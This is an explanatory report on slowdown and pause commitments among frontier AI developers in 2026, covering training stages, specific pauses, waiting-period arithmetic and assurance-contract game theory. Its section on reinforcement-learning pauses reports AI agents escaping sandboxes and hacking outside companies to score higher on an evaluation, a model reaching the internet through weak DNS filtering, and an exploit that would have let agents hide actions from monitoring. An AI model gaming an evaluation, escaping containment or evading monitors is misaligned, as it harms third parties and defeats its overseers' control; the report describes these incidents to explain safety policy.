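# Conditional and collective slowdown commitments among frontier AI developers

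## What slowing together means and where matters stand

A slowdown commitment is a promise by a developer of advanced AI models to improve them more slowly than it could. A company may commit on its own, make its commitment depend on what competitors do, or join them in a common agreement. These promises concern a small group of frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known are American: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini, through its DeepMind division), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, which some news reports call SpaceXAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six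 Weeks*). With gaps that small, even a delay of weeks can change a company's rank.

### How developers make a model

A new model goes through pre-training, reinforcement learning, testing, internal use and release, and a developer can slow any of these stages.

In pre-training, a neural network processes a huge amount of text and other data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next piece of text well. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage of training, and the one that gives a model its basic abilities. Anthropic slowed down at this stage in late 2026, when it moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January.

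Reinforcement learning makes the raw predictor more useful. The developer gives the model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, scores its attempts, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This stage produces much of a model's skill as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser.

Employees and outside evaluators test the model during and after training to measure what it can do, including what it could do for an attacker, and to look for signs that it deceives people or oversteps its limits. These tests carry risks too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.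 The incident gave OpenAI reason to stop evaluation as well as training when it stopped work on its most capable models that September, and its *People must remain in control of the future* confirms that it stopped both.

Before customers can buy a model, the developer's own staff use it, largely to write code and run experiments. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that studies advanced models, described this practice in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham dated 29 November. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and some of those models may never reach the market. Anthropic also restricts such use, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary hostile to the company. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will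 not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though work on safety and security may go ahead.

The last stage is release, when the developer sells access to the model or, in some cases, publishes the weights for anyone to download. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, as Tech Trenches notes.

These stages overlap because a company trains its next generation of models while it tests and sells the current one. Anthropic released two updated models on 9 November, while it was holding back pre-training. It also continued smaller research experiments, which will make up for part of the lost time, according to Amodei's account in UA.News.

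### Slowdowns, pauses and kinds of commitment

A slowdown, which company leaders tend to call "pacing", is a deliberate reduction in the rate at which capabilities advance while development continues. A pause is a temporary stop to a named activity, such as a training run, a release or an internal use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this distinction in a social media post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He said that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress will remain rapid, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be".

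"Pause" and "slowdown" are easily confused when the speaker doesn't say what would stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but also announces that Anthropic has postponed a pre-training run. These positions are consistent because he rejects a halt to all AI development but accepts a pause in one activity, which slows development.

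Commitments also differ in how they depend on rivals. A unilateral commitment holds whatever others do. Anthropic's 14-day rule, for example, applies whether or not OpenAI or Google adopts anything similar. A conditional commitment takes effect only if named others also act. One example is the pause Anthropic proposed in June 2026, in which well-resourced laboratories in several countries would all stop under the same conditions, subject to verification. In a collective commitment, several developers slow together under a single text. For example, five companies might agree that none will begin a larger training run until each has shown that it can monitor its current models.

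The last two can overlap. Fudan University's account of the June report describes the proposed pause as both conditional and collective, and a joint agreement will often take effect only when enough parties have signed. The practical difference is that one company can write a conditional promise alone, while competitors have to agree on the wording of a collective one. Tech Trenches objects that a promise that depends on every rival taking part will never take effect, because at least one will hold out. The objection is fair against a condition of unanimity, but less so against one that requires fewer signatories.

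Calls for common limits are a separate category, and they make up much of what company leaders published in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI wrote on 30 November that it would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, than build it in a way that gives up human control, and it asked every frontier laboratory to commit to the same. But the post attaches no number or date to this statement, so readers can't tell when OpenAI would have to slow down.

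### Why a developer hesitates to slow alone

Suppose two developers are equally far along, and both believe their next models need six more weeks of safety work. If both wait, neither loses ground and both get the work done. If only one waits, the other can take its customers and recruits, and a rushed model is still released on schedule. Each company may prefer that both wait, but press on because it fears the other won't wait.

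Axios likens this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. How closely the comparison fits depends on how a developer ranks the possible outcomes, and in particular on whether it would still race if its rivals slowed. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urges the US government to back an international framework for slowing development and cites "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory can slow down alone. In June, according to Fudan University, Anthropic similarly argued that a laboratory that halted alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims.

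Lack of information makes the problem worse. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. A developer willing to match a rival's restraint cannot do so if it cannot see that restraint. This is one reason proposals for slowing so often come with proposals for outside inspection.

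The argument does not rule out slowing alone, since Anthropic and OpenAI both did so. The market did not obviously punish Anthropic. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay became news, according to Tech Trenches, but an index provider was adding the stock that day, so the rise is hard to interpret. The risk seems to depend on the length of the delay. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race with gaps of a few months, but a company can recover from it. A year's delay would use up the entire lead he claims American companies have over Chinese ones. The fear of losing one's place therefore most discourages long slowdowns, which would also give safety researchers the most time.

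The argument also assumes that every developer would want all of them to slow down, and some may not. The Los Angeles Times reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful laboratories in one country agree on the standards and the speed limit for everyone. A company behind the leaders has reason to suspect that a common slowdown would preserve the current ranking. US policymakers have a similar worry about China, whose openly downloadable models are closing the gap.

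### Recursive self-improvement and the change of 2026

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which in turn help to build the models after them. No company has reported the full form, in which the process runs without human involvement, but partial forms are already routine. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the AI Security Institute's letter, Claude models did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The letter also says that the average OpenAI researcher directs almost six eight-hour days' worth of agent work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, credits self-improvement with the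 recent leap in the company's models and says that Google will keep human oversight of the process.

Most of these figures come from the developers themselves, as the institute acknowledges, and hours of agent work measure activity more than discovery. The institute also says the acceleration might fade because of too few chips, too little new training data, and current models' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own. It believes, though it "remain[s] highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

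The loop could become dangerous well before it reaches its full form. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave the checking to other models, and an error those models miss may affect the next generation. One developer's small lead over the others may also grow by itself if today's best model speeds up work on tomorrow's. A developer would then have more to lose by slowing alone, just when it has more reason to want everyone to slow.

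Calls to slow AI predate these developments. An open letter asked for a pause on giant AI experiments in 2023, and for some years the idea's supporters were mainly academics, sceptics and campaigners. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause "made little sense back then" because developers would have had no good use for the time. The models of 2023 could neither act coherently as agents nor deceive anyone to a significant degree, so there was little in them to study. This argument holds if the purpose of a pause is to run experiments on models. But lawmakers could have used the time just as well in 2023, and Amodei himself counts public deliberation among the benefits of slowing now.

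He gives two reasons for changing his mind. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it plays a growing role in building the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face attack showed him what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, when it disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

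### The position in early December 2026

At least two frontier developers have since slowed parts of their own work. Anthropic's delay to pre-training will last at least six weeks, and the company says it will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and is moving over 100 more employees. After its September pause, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has changed over time. It hopes developers can use perplexity as a shared gauge of progress.

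Competition has continued alongside these steps. Google has released four new versions of Gemini in recent months, and Kavukcuoglu calls being at the frontier "priority zero". According to thezvi in *AI #197*, the newest frontier model in early December was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some common texts and plans exist, but none amounts to a joint slowdown. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). AI companies were also privately discussing a new safety body that month, according to *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026). The AI Security Institute expects to publish draft industry standards within weeks, but these will also be voluntary. Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI, but not until their summit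 in November 2027, and President Trump has dismissed international guardrails (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*).

As of 4 December 2026, no published agreement obliges frontier developers to slow or pause together. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as voluntary and unilateral, and wants Congress to impose similar ones on every frontier company. OpenAI is still asking its rivals for shared standards.

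## Choosing what to slow and working out the time gained

Drafters of a slowdown commitment must first choose which activity to slow, and this choice can matter more than the length of the stop. Postponing one training run by six weeks may delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days, because the developer's researchers keep working on the next model. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed several activities between July and December 2026, and their experience gives some idea of what each kind of stop achieves.

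### Reinforcement learning and research use

A pause in reinforcement learning mainly delays a model's skills as an agent. The developer can still pre-train its next model, run small experiments and sell its current products. Reinforcement learning is a natural stage to pause after a security incident, since models at this stage act on real computer systems and may find a way out of them.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI first took the narrower step of pausing some inference, which is running models it had already trained. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the pause covered jobs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. OpenAI later built a more restricted way to run code and assessed individual jobs before letting them resume.

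On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a larger stop, a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It cited the July attack, rapid progress in its own research, and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. During the halt, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and expanded monitoring. Training then resumed under tighter controls, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*.

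OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it trained at a smaller scale and gathered evidence about how its models behaved. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Many jobs involving Astra also had to wait until staff moved them to environments that met the new security standard, starting with safety and alignment work. Help Net Security notes that the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the model use it covers, so a small part of the slowdown continued after the pause.

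Customers may not have noticed OpenAI's two-week pause. The Rundown AI's *Pacing comes to the AI frontier* (2026) points out that it was already over when OpenAI announced it, and quotes Altman as saying that it would affect "further out releases" and that great models would still ship soon. He also said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

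The third stop began on 20 September. An internal model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when it exploited weak filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, to query an outside chatbot. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours because an automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models.

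OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, after 11 days, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes (sealed-off areas for running untrusted code), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used and added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the September access.

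As Exame notes, OpenAI itself judged that these repairs were enough, and it did not announce the restart until 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

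Anthropic made a similar stop over the summer. In late July it revealed that models being tested had broken into the computer systems of three organisations. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's own post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a narrower scope, saying that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. A developer that stops in this way can keep training in environments it considers less risky.

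The wording of these pauses shows how a company could technically comply without slowing down. OpenAI's August halt applied to models "intended for deployment", which on its face leaves out models a company trains only for its own research. Anthropic's pause depended on which environments counted as higher-risk. There is no evidence that either company exploited such a gap, but if a binding agreement used similar wording, a less scrupulous signatory could relabel a model or reclassify an environment and carry on. A limit on the total computing power a company uses for reinforcement learning would be harder to evade, though it would also stop harmless work.

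### The start of pre-training

Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run from November to January, which postpones the model its later products will be based on. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before training a new generation of models. It needed time to protect its weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.

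The company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is replacing outside software with its own, improving its pre-training data and reinforcement learning environments, and checking whether important new algorithms would make a model harder to monitor before it uses them in training. Some of this work, such as changes to the pre-training data, must be done before the run starts for the new model to benefit, which is a reason to delay this stage rather than a later one.

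But the six-week delay seems to postpone dangerous capabilities only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median estimate was two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped research. Its staff can keep looking for better algorithms and training data, and the run that starts in January will benefit from whatever they find.

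Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", and he could be right too, because he is talking about Anthropic's place in the race. A company can give up weeks of its lead over a rival without much changing the date at which somebody builds a dangerous model. Lifland's estimate also doesn't include the value of the security work. If that work prevents the theft of the weights, the delay may have been worthwhile even if it gained no time.

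A delay of this kind is also hard for outsiders to verify. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that nobody outside will see the run begin. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, did mention a recent decision to delay a new base model "for more than a month". Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches, a critic, accepts that the company moved something. Other delays may not be recorded in such a document. A company waiting for late chips or unfinished data could present the wait as a safety measure, or it could use the time to prepare a larger run. Signatories could prevent the misleading safety claim by filing their training schedules with an outside evaluator before any pause begins.

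### Computing power and release

A cap on computing power limits the size of a training run rather than its date. None of the 2026 measures was a lasting cap, but OpenAI's had much the same effect for a short time in August, when it put its largest run on hold and continued smaller training. A cap on each run delays models that need more computing power than it allows. Researchers can still find more efficient methods, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. A developer could also split one long run into several shorter ones, each under the limit, and pass the weights from one to the next.

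Lifland and his colleagues favour a broader cap, covering all the computing power a company uses for AI research and development. This cap would still apply to runs that are split up, but somebody would have to account for every large cluster and decide which jobs count as research. Amodei prefers to block models that cross set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, though he proposes no values for those levels.

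How much time a cap gains depends on how quickly extra computing power turns into capability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing power loses less ground than one might expect. To take an illustrative figure, if each step took ten times as much as the last, a company that gave up half of its computing power would fall back by about 30% of a step. This makes a cap easier for companies to accept, but it also means a mild cap would slow them only a little.

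Developers could also redirect work instead of cutting the total. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest first setting thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. Their plan would leave useful work alone, but it depends on reliably distinguishing risky research from safe research, and a company would often be the first to make that judgment.

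Delaying release, the last stage, keeps a model away from customers and from people who might misuse it. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. The developer can still use the unreleased model to build a better one, which is why ChinaTalk does not count release delays as pacing. A company that had promised only to slow its releases could therefore keep that promise without slowing its research. Limits on internal use come closer to slowing research. Anthropic also restricted internal use of one model while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

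Under any of these measures, people could keep using existing models. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that businesses could keep finding new uses for today's models, and researchers could keep studying them, even if nobody built anything more powerful.

### Waiting periods

Anthropic's 14-day rule is an example of a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a developer may use a new model for safety work but not to make its successors more capable. Parekh notes that Amodei presents this and his other voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Amodei proposes that legislation require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". A qualified agency could then increase the wait substantially.

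He reasons that no obvious boundary separates routine help with AI research, such as writing code to filter data, from full recursive self-improvement. A waiting period gives researchers time to examine each model before it contributes to the next, without anyone having to define exactly when assistance becomes dangerous.

Research does not stop during the wait, since staff still have the previous model. The time gained therefore depends on how much faster they would have worked with the new one. The following calculation is this report's own arithmetic. Let research proceed at rate r0 with the old model and r1 with the new one, and let the successor require a fixed amount of research, W. Without a wait, the successor takes W/r1 days. With a wait of w days, researchers complete r0 × w of the work in that time and do the rest at the faster rate, which takes (W − r0 × w)/r1 days. Adding the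 w days and subtracting W/r1 gives the delay:

delay = w × (1 − r0/r1)

If the new model makes research 20% faster, r1/r0 is 1.2 and the bracket is one sixth, so a 14-day wait delays the successor by 2.3 days. If the new model triples the speed of research, the bracket is two thirds.

| Speed of research with the new model (old model = 1) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
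| 1.2 | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 3 | 9.3 days | 40 days | 60 days |

The rule therefore slows a developer significantly only when self-improvement is strong. Setting aside a new model that is no better at research than the old one causes no delay. The more the new model would speed up research, the closer the delay comes to the full length of the wait, though it never exceeds it. This is convenient because companies can adopt the rule while it delays them little, and the delay grows with the danger without any change to the rule. But a developer that finds the 14-day wait easy this year has learned little about how hard it would be with a much stronger model, when the developer would be most tempted to drop the rule.

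The best evidence on the current ratio is a METR investigation at Anthropic, which thezvi summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This figure cannot go straight into the formula because it compares two periods, and several models came out in between. If three successive models had contributed equally to a doubling, each would have made research about 26% faster. A 90-day wait would then have delayed each successor by about 19 days, and a 14-day wait by about three.

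However, delays add up over generations. Suppose that three models in a row have the ratios 1.2, 2 and 3, and that each successor takes longer to build than the wait lasts. Waiting 90 days each time would delay the last successor by 120 days in total, and waiting 14 days each time would delay it by about 19. Lifland gets similar totals from a much more detailed model. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. With a 14-day wait throughout, the delays are about two and four weeks respectively. His estimates are all medians of wide distributions, and the ratios in the example above are invented, so the similarity between the two proves nothing.

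Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. His group believes that very low risk would require many years of slowdown. By that standard a gain of a few months is small, but it is far more than he expects from the six-week delay to pre-training. Even 14-day waits would gain more time than that delay, because they repeat with every new model and slow the research itself.

His estimate also assumes that the wait covers every incremental improvement, while Amodei's proposed law covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A developer could therefore improve its models in steps too small to trigger the wait. If the wait ran only from the end of training, the developer could also use an unfinished copy of a model for research while training continued. And if it would have spent the first two weeks testing the model anyway, a 14-day rule would change very little.

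The exemption for safety work is another difficulty. A method that makes training more reliable can also make it faster, and a model assigned to safety work may produce ideas that the capabilities team can use the next day. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, and that Amodei does not say whether anyone checks the 14 days or logs which jobs used the new model. He does suggest that an evaluator could judge which work qualifies. A log of every job, open to an evaluator inside the company, would be a modest addition, and without one it is hard to see how a rival could rely on the promise.

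### Whether a pause leads to a jump

One objection to nearly every kind of pause is that it creates what people in the field call an overhang, a stock of unused chips and ideas. The stock grows because chip factories and researchers keep working while developers hold back. When the pause ends, developers can use all of it at once, and the next model may be a much bigger advance than any before it. Safety researchers would then miss the intermediate models they might have learned from, and society would have less time to adjust to each step.

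Something like this has happened before, although not because of a pause. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast quantities of text already existed in digital form. Developers could use both to train language models. Progress was rapid once companies had a reason to do so, and the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.

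The first reply is that catching up is different from overshooting. If a developer pauses for six weeks and then recovers all the lost ground, its models are roughly where they would have been anyway, and people have had six weeks to repair security flaws and improve their tests. The pause has therefore not sped up AI, but the complaint about the size of the step remains, because the step could still be larger than usual.

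The size of the step depends on how much capability a stockpile can add. Growth of a thousandfold since the start of 2022 is nearly fivefold a year. If that rate continued during a pause, six weeks would add about 20% to the stock of chips. Assuming, as before, that each step in capability takes ten times the computing power, this would provide about 8% of a step, and a year's pause would provide about two thirds of one. Extra chips are thus a weak objection to the pauses of 2026 but a more serious one to the long pauses that Lifland's group wants, unless those pauses also limit the building of new capacity.

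Developers may accumulate ideas more easily than chips during a slowdown, and how much they accumulate again depends on which activity they slow. Delaying pre-training allows the most accumulation because research continues throughout. Lifland's estimate of two or three days implies that Anthropic will recover almost all of the six weeks. A waiting period or a cap on research computing leaves fewer ideas to accumulate because it slows the experiments that produce them. Some knowledge also comes only from large training runs, so developers can't accumulate it until those runs take place.

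A commitment can also control how work restarts. In August OpenAI resumed smaller-scale training first and kept its largest run on hold until it had more evidence about its models' behaviour. A joint agreement could require the same of every signatory, for example by limiting how much larger the first run after a pause may be than the last one before it. Developers would then have to train the intermediate models that a sudden restart would skip, but the slowdown would last longer than the pause.

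## Assurance contracts and other pledges that depend on rivals

After choosing what to slow, a developer has to decide whether its promise should depend on what its rivals do. A pledge to slow if others do, such as Anthropic's, leaves open how many others must act, which ones, and who moves first. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in the context of dikes, streetlights and charity appeals. One of their solutions is the assurance contract, which binds nobody until enough parties have signed.

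### Two reasons to keep racing

A developer may refuse to pause because it fears losing ground to rivals that keep racing, or because it expects its rivals to pause and sees a chance to pull ahead. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates these motives and credits the distinction to Amartya Sen and David Schmidtz. He imagines a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. A resident who works on the dike while the others stay at home loses 100, because a low dike is useless. If everyone works, each gains 900. A resident who stays at home while the others build the dike gains 950, because he is protected without having to work.

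Staying at home is therefore better whatever the others do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. But the dike might still not get built even if nobody in the town would ever knowingly take advantage of the others. A resident who expects the others to stay at home has no reason to work alone, so he stays at home because he lacks assurance that they will turn up, not because he wants to free-ride.

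In an assurance game, the only obstacle to cooperation is the fear that others won't cooperate. Each party prefers to cooperate if the others do and not to cooperate if they don't. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which everybody cooperates and one in which nobody does. Economists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can do better by changing only its own choice.

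Developers in an assurance game mostly need a common starting date and information about one another, such as training schedules. In a prisoner's dilemma they would race even with perfect information, so a pledge has to change what each of them gains by racing. A company that thinks its own next model could be catastrophic may prefer a common pause to a lead, and so face only an assurance game, while one that considers the danger remote, or trusts itself more than its rivals, may prefer the lead. Frontier developers may well differ on this, and their public statements don't show which they prefer, because a company with either preference has reason to say that it would slow down if the others did.

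### Contracts that bind only when enough parties sign

In Tabarrok's town, the mayor can remove the fear of wasted effort by announcing that work will start only if enough volunteers gather to finish the dike. Nobody then risks losing 100, but a resident can still gain 950 by staying at home. If the mayor instead requires every resident to sign, free-riding becomes impossible too, because the dike won't be built if even one resident refuses.

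*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) analyses the same idea as a fundraising rule. Suppose a streetlight costs 1 and each of two neighbours values it at 0.6. A collector buys the light if their contributions reach 1 and otherwise returns the money. If each gives 0.5, both gain. But it is also stable for both to give nothing if each expects the other to do so, since neither would pay the full cost alone.

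Bagnoli and Lipman rule out this failure with a stricter idea of rational behaviour, in which nobody offers more than the light is worth to them, even by mistake. Each neighbour then knows that the other will offer less than 0.6, so an offer of 0.4 or less can never buy the light. Both therefore offer more than 0.4, and the inefficient outcomes disappear. The argument requires each neighbour to know what the light is worth to the other, which Bagnoli and Lipman acknowledge is a very strong assumption. Developers know much less about how seriously their rivals take the risks.

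A simple refund also fails when the good comes in several sizes. In another of Bagnoli and Lipman's examples, two neighbours each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7, and the pair of lights costs 2.3. Both lights are worth buying, but at least one neighbour must contribute 1 or more. If he gives 1 less, he loses only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to him. A pause has the same weakness if each developer offers some number of weeks and the contract adds them up, because each can trim its own offer and lose little. Their remedy is to collect money for one streetlight at a time and stop when a round falls short. Developers could similarly agree on a first month of a pause and then on a second, knowing that a failed round would end the process.

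### An example with four developers

Suppose four equally placed developers each choose whether to race or pause. Each gets 0 if all race and 3 if all pause. If one races while three pause, the one that races gets 5 and the others get 1 each. These invented payoffs create the same temptation as in Tabarrok's town. Without a contract, a developer that expects the other three to pause will race, because it gets 5 by racing and only 3 by pausing.

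Suppose the developers can sign a pledge that takes effect only if enough of them join. If too few sign, everyone races. The table gives one developer's payoffs from signing and from refusing, in that order, under three versions of the pledge.

| Number of other developers that sign | All four must sign | Three are enough | Three are enough, but a three-firm pause gives each signer −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
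| 0 or 1 | 0 or 0 | 0 or 0 | 0 or 0 |
| 2 | 0 or 0 | 1 or 0 | −1 or 0 |
| 3 | 3 or 0 | 3 or 5 | 3 or 5 |

When all four must sign, signing is never worse than refusing. If the other three have signed, refusing prevents the pause and reduces the developer's payoff from 3 to 0. If they haven't, signing has no effect. But each developer holds a veto. The other three stand to gain 9 between them, so the last to sign could demand a large concession, such as an exemption for its largest training run. The pledge can also fail without bad faith, because two developers who expect each other to refuse have no positive reason to sign.

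When signatures from three of the four developers are enough, no single developer can block the pause, but each would prefer to be the one that doesn't sign. In every stable outcome with a pause, exactly three developers sign and get 1 each, while the fourth gets 5. A developer that can credibly refuse first has the advantage, because the other three then know that the pledge needs all of them. The order of signing can therefore determine which developer free-rides.

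If nobody can commit first, each developer has to guess whether the others will sign. If each signs with probability p, a developer that signs instead of refusing gains 1 when exactly two others sign, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), and loses 2 when all three others sign, which has probability p³. The expected gain and loss are equal when p is 0.6. At least three developers then sign only 48% of the time, although all four would be better off with a pause than without one.

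Changing one payoff can make the three-firm pause unstable. Suppose the outsider's lead does so much damage that each of the three developers that pause gets −1 instead of 1. A developer whose signature would complete the trio then prefers to refuse and take 0. If all four have signed, each still does better by leaving. No pause is stable under the three-firm rule, though the unanimous pledge still works. The participation threshold should therefore be no lower than the size of the smallest group whose members would gain from pausing while everyone else raced.

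### Paying signers if the pledge fails

Tabarrok's own proposal, the dominant assurance contract, adds a payment for those who sign if too few others join them. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a resident pledges $80 towards a public good worth $100 to him. He is $20 better off if the project succeeds, and gets his money back plus a bonus if it fails. When every signature is needed, he gains by signing whatever he expects the others to do, so the project no longer fails just because people expect it to.

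In the four-developer example, even a tiny bonus gives each developer a positive reason to sign the unanimous pledge. If three signatures suffice, the bonus removes the outcomes in which almost no one signs, but one developer still stays out. A bonus of 1 raises the balanced probability of signing from 60% to about 69%, and the chance of a pause from 48% to about 64%.

But a bonus can't make the contract work if the threshold is too low. Tabarrok shows that if success leaves signers worse off than failure would, the contract attracts exactly one signer fewer than it needs. In the −1 version, two developers would sign, collect their bonuses from the sponsor and keep racing.

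The bonus also needs a sponsor. In Tabarrok's model, an entrepreneur offers it because he earns a profit when the project goes ahead. No entrepreneur would profit from a pause in this way, so a government or a foundation would probably have to fund the bonus. The bonus would have to be smaller than what signers gain if the pledge succeeds, which is 3 in the unanimous case. Otherwise, they would prefer the pledge to fail. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* warns that people might pledge only in the hope of the bonus and then try to sabotage the contract. A developer could do this by signing publicly while quietly encouraging a rival to refuse.

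The guarantee of success also disappears when the parties' valuations are private. In a case Tabarrok works out, individual values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and a profit-seeking entrepreneur sets terms under which a large project succeeds only half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, another LessWrong post, argues that these contracts can't raise much money where it is hard to find many people who value the good above some minimum. A sponsor of a pause would have far fewer parties to find, but would still have to estimate what the pause is worth to each frontier developer.

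### Matching pledges

A developer can also promise to match what its rivals do. Such promises can be circular, though they look simpler than a common contract. If two companies each say "we will pause if you do", both keep their word whether they both pause or both race, and the promises don't determine which will happen.

Partial matching is worse. If two developers each promise to pause for 80% as long as the other, both promises hold only if neither pauses. Now suppose the first developer adds two unconditional weeks. It pauses for 2 + 0.8y weeks, where y is its rival's pause, and the rival still pauses for 80% as long as the first. The first then pauses for about five and a half weeks and the rival for about four and a half. A small unilateral step can thus lead to a much larger joint one, provided that the rival has already promised to match it. Anthropic's delay to pre-training was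 an unconditional step of this sort, but no other developer had published a pledge to respond in proportion.

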